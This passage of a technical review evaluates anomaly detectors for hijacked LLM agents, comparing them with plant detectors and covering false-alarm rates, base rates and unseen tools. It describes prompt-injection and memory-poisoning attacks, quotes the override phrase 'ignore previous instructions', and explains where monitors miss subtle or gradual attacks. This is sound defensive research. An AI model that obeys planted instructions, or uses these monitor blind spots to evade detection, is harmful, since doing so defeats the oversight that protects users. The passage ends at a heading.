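Counts of detected attacks at SWaT are roughly comparable between studies that use the same list of 36 attacks. Kim, Yun and Kim detected 29, Kravchik and Shabtai 31 (the total they later gave for their 2018 network, instead of 32) and Shalyga and colleagues 25. These counts are too close to rank, because the studies differ in time allowances, repeated runs and lucky hits. Inoue and colleagues' neural network detected only 13, and those differences probably can't explain so large a gap. A higher count is better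 only if false alarms don't rise with it, and few papers report the number of false-alarm events.

Unadjusted F1 scores on SWaT are only loosely comparable because researchers remove different tags and choose thresholds differently, but it is still useful to compare them with a simple baseline. Shalyga and colleagues' neural networks scored 0.796 to 0.812, about the same as the untrained network's 0.789 and MinMax's median of 0.80. There is therefore no clear evidence from these scores that the trained networks had learned more than which readings were unusually high or low. Kravchik and Shabtai's PCA scored higher, at 0.879, but they chose the tags partly by looking at the test data.

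Adjusted scores can't be compared with unadjusted ones, and random scores achieve an adjusted F1 above 0.95 on SWaT. F1 scores from different plants can't be compared either. The same method, MinMax, had a median F1 of 0.80 on SWaT but 0.52 on WADI. Lamberts and colleagues found that papers in the field use only 1.3 datasets on average, so most detectors have no second result that would reveal such a drop.

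## Detectors trained on normal agent traces

In tests on agent traces, detectors trained only on normal behaviour have caught from about a tenth of abnormal cases to all of them. Much of this variation depends on which parts of a trace the detector uses and whether the normal and abnormal traces came from the same source.

An agent trace lacks most of what makes a plant predictable. The user's task, rather than physics, connects its steps, and the task changes from one session to the next. Only a few relations between steps are fixed, such as that an agent can't cancel an order by its number until the user or an earlier response has supplied that number.

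Sessions can also be very short. Runs in AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents' resistance to planted instructions, are only three to five tool calls long, according to *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026).

| | SWaT log | Agent traces |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 51 numbers | Tool name, arguments and response, mostly text |
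| Length | Days of continuous operation | Three to five calls per run in AgentDojo |
| What connects the records | Physics and a fixed control program | The user's task |
| Normal data | About 480,000 records of one process | 605 sessions covering 80 tasks in Zavrak's main dataset |

These differences make forecasting harder. A tank's level can change only slightly in one second, but an agent that has just read a payroll file could reasonably summarise it, email it or save a copy. A model trained to minimise squared error tends to forecast an average of these options, which matches none of them, so a legitimate step can have a large forecast error. This is an inference from how such models work. In practice, researchers have mostly built detectors that judge a whole session at once.

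### Metadata and content

A detector takes numbers as input, so engineers first have to encode each step. A metadata encoding records which tools the agent called, in what order, and how long the responses were. A content encoding uses a language model to turn the text of the arguments and responses into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

Zavrak's metadata encoding has 36 numbers for each call in the main dataset. Of these, 34 show which tool the agent used, one gives the length of the response, and one is a hash of the arguments, a number computed from their text. Matching hashes mean that two calls probably had the same arguments, but changing one character in a file path gives an unrelated hash. The content encoding has 768 numbers per call, half for the arguments and half for the response. It uses only the first 512 characters of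 each, so instructions planted further down in a long document would not affect the encoding.

When an agent emails a payroll file, the metadata are nearly identical whether the recipient is the user's accountant or an attacker. The hash differs, but it would differ for any two addresses. The content encoding includes the address, but only as a few characters in a text that may also contain much of the file, so the embedding might hardly change.

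Engineers can also monitor the computer on which the agent runs. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded the system calls of agents' tools, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. They reduced about 3,500 events per session to 57 counts, rates and ratios. These data are numeric, like a plant log, but they don't clearly separate attacks from harmless sessions. On the most useful of these measures, the median malicious session matched the median harmless one, and the two groups differed only in roughly the most extreme tenth of sessions. The researchers trained their detectors on labelled attacks. A detector trained only on normal sessions, using the same numbers, would probably catch only the attacks that caused unusually heavy activity, though this is an inference.

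### Results with each encoding

Zavrak compared the metadata and content encodings on RAS-Eval, a collection of 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked agent sessions. (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki cite this detector as MCPShield in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026).) The table shows the AUROC of the same type of classifier on a random sample of test sessions and on test sessions only from tasks missing from the training data.

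| Encoding | Random split | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With a random split, the classifier had already trained on other sessions of the tasks it was tested on. Each task uses particular tools, so the classifier could learn which tool patterns went with attacks on that task. This helped little on new tasks, where metadata did only modestly better than guessing. Scores from content also fell on new tasks, but much less, and the best graph network reached 0.917.

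Those networks represent a session as a graph, with links between consecutive calls and between calls that share data. The links added little. A network without them scored 0.896, and an ensemble of decision trees that used only pooled embeddings scored 0.975. In industrial plants, by contrast, modelling related tags together made detection more complete.

Content helped much less when the attacker altered only a tool's input. In one test run, the detector caught 87% of attacks that changed both inputs and responses, 82% of those that changed only responses, and 37% of those that changed only inputs (21 of 57 sessions). Zavrak points out that replacing one file path or document number with another may move the embedding no more than normal variation does. SWaT's detectors had similar trouble with faked readings inside the normal range.

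All these classifiers used labelled attacks, so their results are evidence about the encodings but not about normal-only training. Zavrak came closer to normal-only training by pre-training a network on harmless sessions alone. The network learned to give similar representations to two slightly altered copies of each session, and was then trained as a classifier on labelled examples. With all the labels, its AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.944 for a network trained on labelled data from the start. With a tenth of the labels, where pre-training should have helped most, it scored 0.686 against 0.800. Pre-training therefore brought no gain. But the pre-trained network never scored a session by its distance from normal behaviour, so this result doesn't rule out detectors that do.

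The content results may also be too favourable. The harmless sessions came from eight language models, while every attack in RAS-Eval targeted one model, GLM-4-Flash, so a classifier could have partly learned that model's writing style. Zavrak checked that metadata did not identify the model but could not rule out that content did. On ATBench, a collection of about 1,000 safe and unsafe traces with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the graph network's AUROC was only 0.762.

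Shavit tested metadata in a detector that was trained only on normal sessions. AgentDojo's runs were too short to show habits, so the test joined 20 to 30 tasks into each session and simulated 12 users with different mixtures of tasks. For every window of 20 calls, the detector measured how often the agent used each tool, how varied the arguments were and how the calls were spaced in time. It then calculated how far these measurements were from the user's usual ones:

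*D* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ(Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹(*x* − *μ*))

Here *x* holds the measurements for the current window, *μ* their normal average and Σ their normal variances and correlations. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. *D* gives less weight to measurements that normally vary a lot, just as dividing a residual by its standard deviation does.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, versions of a detector trained on normal agent traces caught 7–12% of hijacked sessions. Flagging sessions at random would have caught 5%. The hijack affected only one or two tasks in each session, so most of what the detector measured was normal. A separate check that compared every call with a plan made from the user's request caught 76% at the same false-positive rate.

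### Matching a plan to its task

A detector trained only on normal traces can also take the user's request as input. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) combines an autoencoder with a network that learns which plans suit which tasks. It is a neural network, although Zavrak lists it as rule-based.

One part of the network converts the task description into 128 numbers. Another reads the plan one step at a time, using a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. It compresses the plan into another 128 numbers and then rebuilds the steps from them. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

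*L* = *L*(match) + 0.5 × *L*(reconstruction)

The second term is the squared reconstruction error. The first compares a task with its own plan and with a plan for some other task:

*L*(match) = max(0, *d*(task, own plan) − *d*(task, other plan) + 1)

where *d* is the distance between the two sets of 128 numbers. This term falls to zero once the task's own plan is closer than the other plan by at least 1. Plans for other tasks serve as examples of a mismatch, so the network can learn to spot one without any examples of attacks.

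Advani trained the detector on 5,752 good plans from two public datasets. GPT-5 created the anomalies by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into other good plans. In one example, a plan for changing a family's phone contracts also included a step to look for new apps to download.

| Training objective | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.75 |
| Task matching only | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.92 |

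Half the plans in this comparison were anomalous, so flagging every plan would give an F1 of 0.67. Reconstruction error, the basis of most of the SWaT detectors, scored only moderately higher. Using knowledge of the task improved detection more, and combining it with reconstruction error gave the best results.

Simpler normal-only methods did worse still. Advani averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a plan and gave the result to standard detectors. On the test data, a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input into a probability distribution instead of a fixed set of numbers, had an F1 of 0.69. A one-class SVM scored 0.55 and an isolation forest 0.53, both below the 0.63 that flagging everything would have scored. Averaging the steps hides one strange step among many ordinary ones, much as averaging residuals hides one tampered sensor.

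The F1 of 0.92 may be optimistic. Advani fitted the network to normal plans but chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a validation set containing synthetic anomalies. The same GPT-5 procedure produced the anomalies in the test set, so the threshold suited the test set unusually well. An operator with no attack examples could generate anomalies in the same way, but real attacks might get quite different anomaly scores.

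Inserting steps also makes a plan longer, so the detector could have relied partly on length, particularly for short plans, where two extra steps are a large change. This could partly explain why the F1 was 0.96 for plans of two to five steps but 0.87 for plans of more than ten. Another explanation, from Advani, is that the GRU has to compress every plan into 128 numbers, whatever its length, so long valid plans have larger reconstruction errors and cause more false alarms. A plant detector avoids this problem because all its windows are the same length.

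Advani also tested the detector on real failures and attacks, where it flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked traces from RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failure logs from Who&When, a collection of runs by groups of agents. Neither test set contained normal traces, so the false-positive rate is unknown for both. A detector that flagged anything unlike its training data, including every harmless RAS-Eval session, could have got the same results. This would be easy to check by running the detector on RAS-Eval's harmless sessions, 605 of which Zavrak used.

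The published precision and recall on the synthetic test imply a false-positive rate of about 5% overall, or 50 of 1,000 normal plans. The rate was nearly 10% on the dataset that describes steps in ordinary language and about 4% on the one that lists structured tool calls.

### Several kinds of normal behaviour

SWaT does one job in one way, so a single model of normal operation is reasonable. Agents shop, search, write code and delegate work to other agents, so a session can be typical of one activity but look nothing like the average across all of them.

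*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing normal behaviour into groups. Its detector first turns a trace into a graph. Each step becomes a node labelled with the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and whether it succeeded. Links show which steps followed, delegated to or supplied data to others.

The researchers then create altered copies of each normal graph. Some alterations are harmless, such as swapping two independent steps. Others break one of four regularities they expect in normal work:

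- an agent takes on a task outside its role
- a step uses data from an unusual source
- a hand-off between agents is missing or added
- a retry loop goes on too long

Two networks, one for the labels and one for the shape of the graph, learn to place a normal graph close to its harmless copies and far from the broken ones. The software then sorts the normal graphs into 150 groups. The score of a new graph is its squared distance from the centre of the nearest group:

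*S* = min over *k* of ‖*z* − *cₖ*‖²

where *z* is the position of the new graph and *cₖ* is the centre of group *k*. The threshold comes from the scores of the normal training graphs, so unlike Advani's it requires no anomalies.

Zhang and colleagues trained Skynet on 4,494 normal traces. It raised false alarms on five of 562 other normal traces (0.89%). It detected all 111 attack traces in one test set, all 200 traces of ordinary agent failures in another, and 83% of the 497 unsafe traces in ATBench. Within ATBench, it detected 95% of direct prompt injections, in which malicious instructions arrive through the user's channel, but 74% of indirect ones, in which the instructions are hidden in material the agent reads. The researchers say that the attacks Skynet missed most often were those that looked most like normal work, and they recommend adding checks on content.

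The groups mattered more than any other component. With one group instead of 150, recall on all the abnormal traces together fell from 94.8% to 65.6%, with the same number of false alarms. Without the broken copies, recall was 90.7% and there were six false alarms instead of four. This small drop is reassuring for normal-only training, because the broken copies reflect the designers' ideas about what attacks look like. But changes of four or five points may be chance, since the complete detector had a recall of 94.8% in this comparison and 89.4% in the main experiment on the same data. The 29-point drop from using a single group is much too large to be chance.

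### Normal and abnormal traces from different sources

Skynet's normal traces came from agents in simulated household, science and shopping environments, while its abnormal traces came from three other collections. A detector could have done well just by recognising which collection a trace came from. Abbasi and colleagues mention the separate sources in their review of 11 evaluations of agent detectors.

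Zavrak's results suggest that this matters. On ATBench, the best classifier, trained on labelled attacks, had an AUROC of 0.784. At its threshold it caught 61% of unsafe traces, with a false-positive rate of 21%. Skynet caught 83% of the unsafe traces in the same collection without any labelled attacks, and its false-positive rate was under 1%. The encodings differ, so Skynet may be better. But Zavrak used ATBench's own safe traces as the normal cases, which is a harder test than using traces of household and shopping tasks. Running Skynet on those 503 safe traces would show how many it flags.

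The result on ordinary agent failures is harder to explain away, because some of those failures occurred in the same household and shopping environments as the normal traces. But a different research group collected the failure traces, and may have used different agents or logged them differently.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an autoencoder that other researchers had designed for industrial internet-of-things equipment. This is the nearest thing to a direct transfer of a method from plants to agents. The autoencoder caught 87% of all the abnormal traces, compared with 89% for Skynet, which was built for agents, and it caught slightly more than Skynet on ATBench. However, it raised more false alarms than Skynet. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 2.14% for the autoencoder, or 12 of 562 traces, but the precision and accuracy reported for the two larger tests imply a rate between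 about 3.5% and 9%. The separate sources may have helped both detectors.

*AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) avoids the problem by making every attack from a normal example. It studies agents that generate user interfaces, such as a payment form or a page with an approval button. The study's software produced 3,000 harmless interface descriptions and turned copies of other harmless descriptions into attacks. In one type of attack, a button labelled "View invoice" secretly deletes an account.

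Their autoencoder works much like the ones for industrial plants. It compresses 18 measurements of an interface into eight numbers, and its threshold is the 95th percentile of the errors on normal training examples. It caught 147 of 200 attacks (73.5%), with 39 false alarms among 600 harmless interfaces (6.5%). A random forest trained on labelled attacks caught 148, with only three false alarms. The labels barely changed the number of attacks caught but removed most of the false alarms.

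Knowledge of the attacks still influenced the autoencoder's design. Its 18 measurements include a count of words such as "password" and a score for harmless labels attached to dangerous actions, both of which Uddin and Hajira designed with these attacks in mind. They also rejected a version that compressed the measurements to 16 numbers because it rebuilt the attacks too well, a choice that an operator with no examples of attacks could not have made.

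The attacks that made the smallest changes were the hardest to detect. If one button in an interface of 20 components has a misleading label, the mismatch score is only 1/20, or 0.05. Even the random forest missed many such cases. Uddin and Hajira suggest scoring each component separately.

### Comparing a model's internal states

Some detectors monitor the activations of the agent's language model, the thousands of intermediate numbers it produces as it processes text. An operator with access to them can record their usual values during normal work.

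Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use this method to find runs that fail without an error message. Their agents handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers. The reference for normal behaviour consists only of successful runs. For each step, the detector calculates:

*z* = ‖(*h* − *μ*)/*σ*‖ / √*d*

where *h* holds the *d* activations just before the agent acts, and *μ* and *σ* are their mean and standard deviation in successful runs. The highest value of *z* in a run is its score, so ordinary steps cannot hide a strange one.

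| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 |
| Text embeddings | 0.551 |

Counting steps worked better than comparing embeddings of the text with those of successful runs. Part of the activations' advantage also came from length, and the AUROC fell to 0.679 after Naagarajan and Streif adjusted for it. These results are a reason to check whether length alone explains part of Trajectory Guard's performance.

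The text detector's performance depended on which model played the customer. With GPT-4o as the customer, text embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.805. With a smaller open model as the customer and the agent's settings unchanged, the AUROC fell to 0.547, while the AUROC for activations rose slightly from 0.781 to 0.810. This suggests that Zavrak's strong results with embeddings may not carry over to conversations with different users. Zavrak's classifiers were also trained on labelled examples, while this detector compared every run with a single average of successful text.

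The activation detector still worked when unlabelled failures made up about 30% of the runs in its reference, which is encouraging because real logs are unlikely to be clean. But most of the failures were the agent giving up, not attacks. On failures with no visible sign of trouble, the detector's AUROC was 0.624. It also needs the model's activations, which companies that use a closed model over the internet can't access.

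Other researchers apply the idea to groups of agents. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) averages the activations of agents known to be normal and flags any agent whose activations are far from that average. It can also update the average with agents it judged normal in earlier rounds. This suggests that updating could help an attacker who changes an agent's behaviour gradually, since each small change would become part of the average. *BlindGuard* (2025) also trains only on normal interactions between agents, and scores how likely each agent is to be malicious. *TrajAD* (2026) instead learns from labelled errors to find the step where a run went wrong.

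### False alarms on live traffic

No published study appears to measure the false alarm rate of detectors trained only on normal traces when they run on live agent traffic. The available rates come from benchmarks, simulations and generated examples.

| Detector | Normal cases tested | Source | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard (Advani) | 1,000 plans | Two public datasets | About 5%, calculated from precision and recall |
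| Skynet (Zhang and colleagues) | 562 traces | Simulated household, science and shopping tasks | 0.89% |
| AegisUI autoencoder (Uddin and Hajira) | 600 interfaces | Generated by a program | 6.5% |
| Tool-use habits (Shavit) | 240 sessions | Benchmark runs joined together | Set at 5% |
| Activations (Naagarajan and Streif) | 64 successful runs | Simulated customers | Set at 10% |

These samples are small as well as artificial. Skynet raised five false alarms in 562 traces, so its underlying false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%, even for the same kinds of task. Live users would also bring tasks that none of these collections contains. Abbasi and colleagues warn that their findings, from two benchmarks, may not apply to traffic from deployed agents.

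The attacks may be out of date too. Shavit used recorded runs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and nearly half of the attacks in those runs succeeded. In a small live trial with a current agent, none did. A detector that detects those old hijacks might miss the ones that work on newer models.

The closest evidence from everyday use comes from *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026), which describes a tool for coding agents. The tool compares each prompt with short descriptions of good and bad working habits and warns when the prompt is closer to the bad ones. Its bad examples describe known mistakes, so this isn't normal-only training. On real sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, the tool raised many false alerts over automatic messages from the surrounding software, such as notices that a task had finished, because their technical vocabulary resembled some of the bad examples. Filtering out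 these messages cut false alerts by an estimated 80%, but that figure doesn't show how many were left. The cause was similar in SWaT, where a harmless pump that had never run in training set off most of the unexplained alarms.

Companies already offer this kind of monitoring. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service in which small, fast models screen agents' logs for outliers, and a slower analysis examines the flagged sessions. Google presumably has data on false alarms in live use. An operator could collect similar data without staging attacks, by running a detector on a few weeks of ordinary sessions and investigating every alarm.

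## Detection when attacks are rare and tools are new

Attacks make up around half of the cases in many tests of agent detectors, but hijacked sessions are probably a small minority in everyday use. A detector whose false-positive rate looks harmless in a test can therefore produce mostly false alarms in practice. New tools can make this worse by raising the false-positive rate.

### Precision and the base rate

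Suppose an operator monitors *N* sessions and the base rate of hijacking is *p*. The detector has recall *T* and false-positive rate *F*. It raises *pTN* true alarms on the hijacked sessions and (1 − *p*)*FN* false alarms on the others. When the true alarms are divided by all alarms, *N* cancels out:

precision = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

For half of all alarms to be true, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, which gives *F* = *pT* / (1 − *p*). The table shows the highest false-positive rate an operator could accept at a recall of 0.8.

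| Base rate | Half of alarms true | Nine in ten alarms true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8.9% | 0.99% |
| 1 in 50 | 1.6% | 0.18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.009% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.008% | 0.0009% |

Rates this low are hard even to measure. An operator would have to run a detector on about 37,500 normal sessions without a false alarm to be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 0.008%. The agent tests described so far used at most 1,000 normal cases each.

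The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this idea to computer security. Its example is a hypothetical small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector caught every one of those records and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be true. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be true.

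Recall matters much less than the false-positive rate. When Axelsson lowered recall from 100% to 70%, the share of true alarms fell only from 66% to 58%. The limiting factor is how often the detector flags normal activity, which is also the weak point of normal-only training. Axelsson had results for anomaly detectors from only one study, and their false-positive rates were all at least ten times too high. The comparison may be a little harsh, because an intruder who uses a stolen account for days leaves far more than ten records.

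Even a precision of one half may be too low. Axelsson cites research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

The next table applies the formula to the results of three agent detectors trained only on normal behaviour, and to those of the random forest that Uddin and Hajira trained on labelled attacks.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 50 | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
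|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet, on ATBench | 83% | 0.89% | 66% | 0.9% |
| AegisUI autoencoder | 73.5% | 6.5% | 19% | 0.1% |
| Shavit's tool-use habits, best version | 12% | 5% | 5% | 0.02% |
| AegisUI random forest | 74% | 0.5% | 75% | 1.5% |

Skynet's figures look usable if one session in 50 is hijacked, though they are probably too optimistic because its normal and abnormal traces came from different sources. If one session in 10,000 is hijacked, an operator would investigate about 89 false alarms for each hijacked session, and the detector would still miss some hijacks. At the one-in-50 rate, alarms from the AegisUI random forest are four times as likely to be true as those from the autoencoder.

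### False alarms per call and per session

A detector that checks every tool call has several chances to raise a false alarm in each session. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this with detectors that screen tool responses for planted instructions. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attack, which produced 339 harmless responses, about 3.5 per task. One detector, ProtectAI v1, flagged only 3.5% of the responses but raised at least one false alarm in 12.4% of the tasks. Another, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of the responses, including one that contained only a notice that the user's password had been updated, and raised at least one false alarm in 59.8% of the tasks.

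If false alarms on different calls are independent, a detector with a false alarm rate of *f* per call has a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of raising at least one in a session of *n* calls. For ProtectAI v1, this formula predicts 11.7%, close to the measured 12.4%. If an agent makes 20 calls per session, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.08% per call to stay within the 1.6% limit over the whole session.

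Industrial networks have the same problem on a larger scale. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.56% for a neural detector of traffic floods on one public dataset. At that rate, the 340 flows a second on the study's own test network would produce nearly two false alerts every second.

### How rare hijacked sessions might be

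The share of live agent sessions that attackers hijack is unknown, but measurements of the public web give a rough idea of how often agents might encounter planted instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". It confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000.

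An agent that read 20 random pages per session would encounter a page with such instructions in about one session in 6,200. In tests of 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. Even at that rate, the agent would follow them in only about one session in 78,000.

This calculation could be far off in either direction. Agents don't choose pages at random, and the 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Many of the instructions were closer to pranks than attacks; the most common one asks for random numbers. But a search for known phrases misses unusual wording, and web pages are only one route of attack. Someone who emails a company's agent directly can make attacks on it much more frequent. Google also ran a similar search on several snapshots of the web and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025.

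Both searches ran into the base-rate problem. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 phrases in their main web archive, but only 12,075 were real planted instructions. Google reports that most matches from a simple search were harmless, often because they came from articles about this kind of attack.

### A high AUROC with mostly false alarms

Abbasi and colleagues examined evaluations of 11 detectors of hijacked or abnormal agents, including Skynet, Trajectory Guard and Zavrak's classifiers. In test sets that included both normal cases and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six included no test on data from a second benchmark or source.

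They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 agent sessions written by a language model. The sessions cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work, and use 103 different tools. All the trained detectors in this study learned from labelled attacks. The simplest was a logistic regression, which weighted and added up ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of calls and the variety of tools. A second version also counted how often the agent called each tool. The third, a GRU, processed the sequence of tools. The fourth used the words in the whole trace.

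Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. They then calculated what would happen if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 294 | 0.054 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 203 | 0.076 |
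| Tool sequence (GRU) | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 58 | 0.238 |
| Words | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 15 | 1.000 |

The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which about 15 were true. An AUROC of 0.879 means that a random normal session scores higher than a random hijacked one about 12% of the time. When 2% of sessions are hijacked, there are 49 normal sessions for every hijacked one, so on average about six normal sessions score higher than a given hijacked one. If one session in 1,000 were hijacked, the same detector's precision would be 0.4%, or one true alert in 250.

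The word-based detector's near-perfect result is weak evidence that it can detect hijacking, because AgentDrift's generator used a different template for each category of session. For instance, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions but in only 5% of the attacked ones.

Precision also depends on how many normal sessions are easy to mistake for attacks. AgentDrift includes such sessions, known as "hard negatives". The detector that used behaviour and tool counts flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of hard negatives. Its precision of 0.076 is for a mix in which 27% of normal sessions were hard negatives. It would be 0.117 if all the normal sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives.

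*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors that screen text for planted instructions. The best one had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about 31% of harmless prompts on security-related topics taken from public collections. A company whose staff use agents for security work may have many sessions with such prompts. The same detector's precision fell from 0.893 when one input in ten was an attack to 0.070 when one in 1,000 was.

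The same thing can happen with patterns of actions. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) studies attacks that plant false information in an agent's stored memory. One version of its detector flagged 73.7% of harmless sessions, including every one in which the agent looked something up in memory before sending a message. The attack requires that sequence, but looking something up first is also a normal way to use memory.

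### Tools missing from the training data

In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, new tasks barely affected detection as long as the tools stayed the same. A logistic regression on tool counts alone had an AUROC of 0.777 on the standard split and 0.788 on unseen tasks. Zavrak's metadata classifier had done much worse on unseen tasks, but all AgentDrift tasks of the same kind share a set of tools.

To isolate the effect of new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some tools in the test sessions and changed nothing else. Hiding a tool's name made it look new to the detector.

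| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Tool sequence (GRU) | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

The GRU went from the best of these three detectors to the worst. In 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked, its false-positive rate of 0.737 means it would flag 722 of the 980 normal ones. Even if it also flagged all 20 hijacked sessions, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be true, barely better than the 2% expected from picking sessions at random.

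The decline was gradual. Once about half of the calls used hidden tools, counting tools was no longer better than using the ten behavioural features. An operator who adds one tool to an agent that already has 20 should therefore see a much smaller effect, unless the agent uses the new tool constantly.

#### Why unknown tools look suspicious

The GRU represents each tool as a list of numbers that training adjusts, with one extra list for any unknown tool. Every tool in the training sessions was known, so the network never learned useful values for the extra list. Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all the network's numbers slightly at each training step, also shrank the numbers in that list. When a new tool later appears, the detector feeds this meaningless list into the rest of the network.

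In a further test, Abbasi and colleagues trained the detectors on four kinds of work and tested them on the fifth, which used entirely different tools. Unknown tools don't necessarily make a session look suspicious, but in this test they did. They raised the GRU's average score for normal sessions by about 6.5 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by nearly 700.

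The logistic regression had a related fault. If a session contains only new tools, all its tool counts are zero, a combination that almost never occurs in training. The detector added the same amount to the score of every such session, enough to multiply the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. This didn't change the order of their scores, but it pushed many normal sessions over the threshold. The order got worse because the detector had learned its weights for behaviour together with the tool counts, and those weights worked less well without the counts.

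#### Training with some tools hidden

Dropout, which randomly removes parts of the input during training, largely fixed the GRU. Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name in the training sessions with the unknown-tool entry 20% of the time, so the network learned to score sessions with some names missing. Its false-positive rate then stayed between 0.053 and 0.070, however many tools they hid in the test. Its AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794 as they hid more tools, because tool names help distinguish attacks from normal sessions. When all the tools were known, its AUROC of 0.943 was no worse than the original network's 0.936.

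A detector can also encode a tool by the meaning of its name. Abbasi and colleagues built a detector that turned the text of every step into an embedding, so a new tool called "send_message" would be close to a familiar "send_email". Its AUROC was still 0.904 to 0.959 on unfamiliar kinds of work.

Its threshold carried over less well. In medical, coding and web sessions, the false-positive rate rose from 0.001 to between 0.046 and 0.106. In email and banking, the scores moved the other way, and recall fell to 0.620 and 0.345. A detector can therefore rank sessions well in a new setting while its old threshold produces too many alarms or too few.

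These tests are harsher than most real changes because the sessions are artificial and every tool is new at once. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one group of recorded AgentDojo tasks at a time, adding tool counts to the behavioural features did not consistently make the logistic regression worse.

### Resetting the threshold without labels

An operator who notices a flood of alarms could raise the threshold until the number is manageable, without knowing which sessions are attacks. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from the new kind of work, choosing a threshold that restored the original alert rate. The false-positive rate of the detector that used behaviour and tool counts fell from between 0.503 and 0.722 to between 0.217 and 0.312 on average.

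That was a large improvement, but the rate was still above the original 0.192. The GRU did worse. When the researchers repeated the analysis for a 2% base rate, its recall dropped to between 0.123 and 0.273, so it missed at least seven in ten hijacked sessions.

Moving the threshold can't help where new tools have made normal sessions score as more anomalous than hijacked ones. The number of alarms would return to its usual level, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the detector was working again.

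### Testing on a second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors trained on AgentDrift against recorded AgentDojo sessions, 2,294 of them hijacked and 392 normal. Only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift. All five trained detectors had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The one that used behaviour and tool counts flagged 22.4% of normal sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones.

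Training the same types of detector on other AgentDojo tasks raised the AUROC to between 0.741 and 0.996, so the task was learnable. The word-based detector again scored highest among them, but a simple search for five fixed phrases from AgentDojo's attacks did even better, at 0.998. The word-based detector had mostly learned to recognise the benchmark's wording, and it also flagged 31% of sessions in which an attack was attempted but failed.

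The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a hijack, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Liu's results suggest that the form of the training data is one factor. At a false-positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95% of the planted instructions in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on text resembling agents' inputs, caught 82% of the AgentDojo attacks and all of those in a second agent benchmark, although its training data had no overlap with either agent benchmark.

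#### A language model as the monitor

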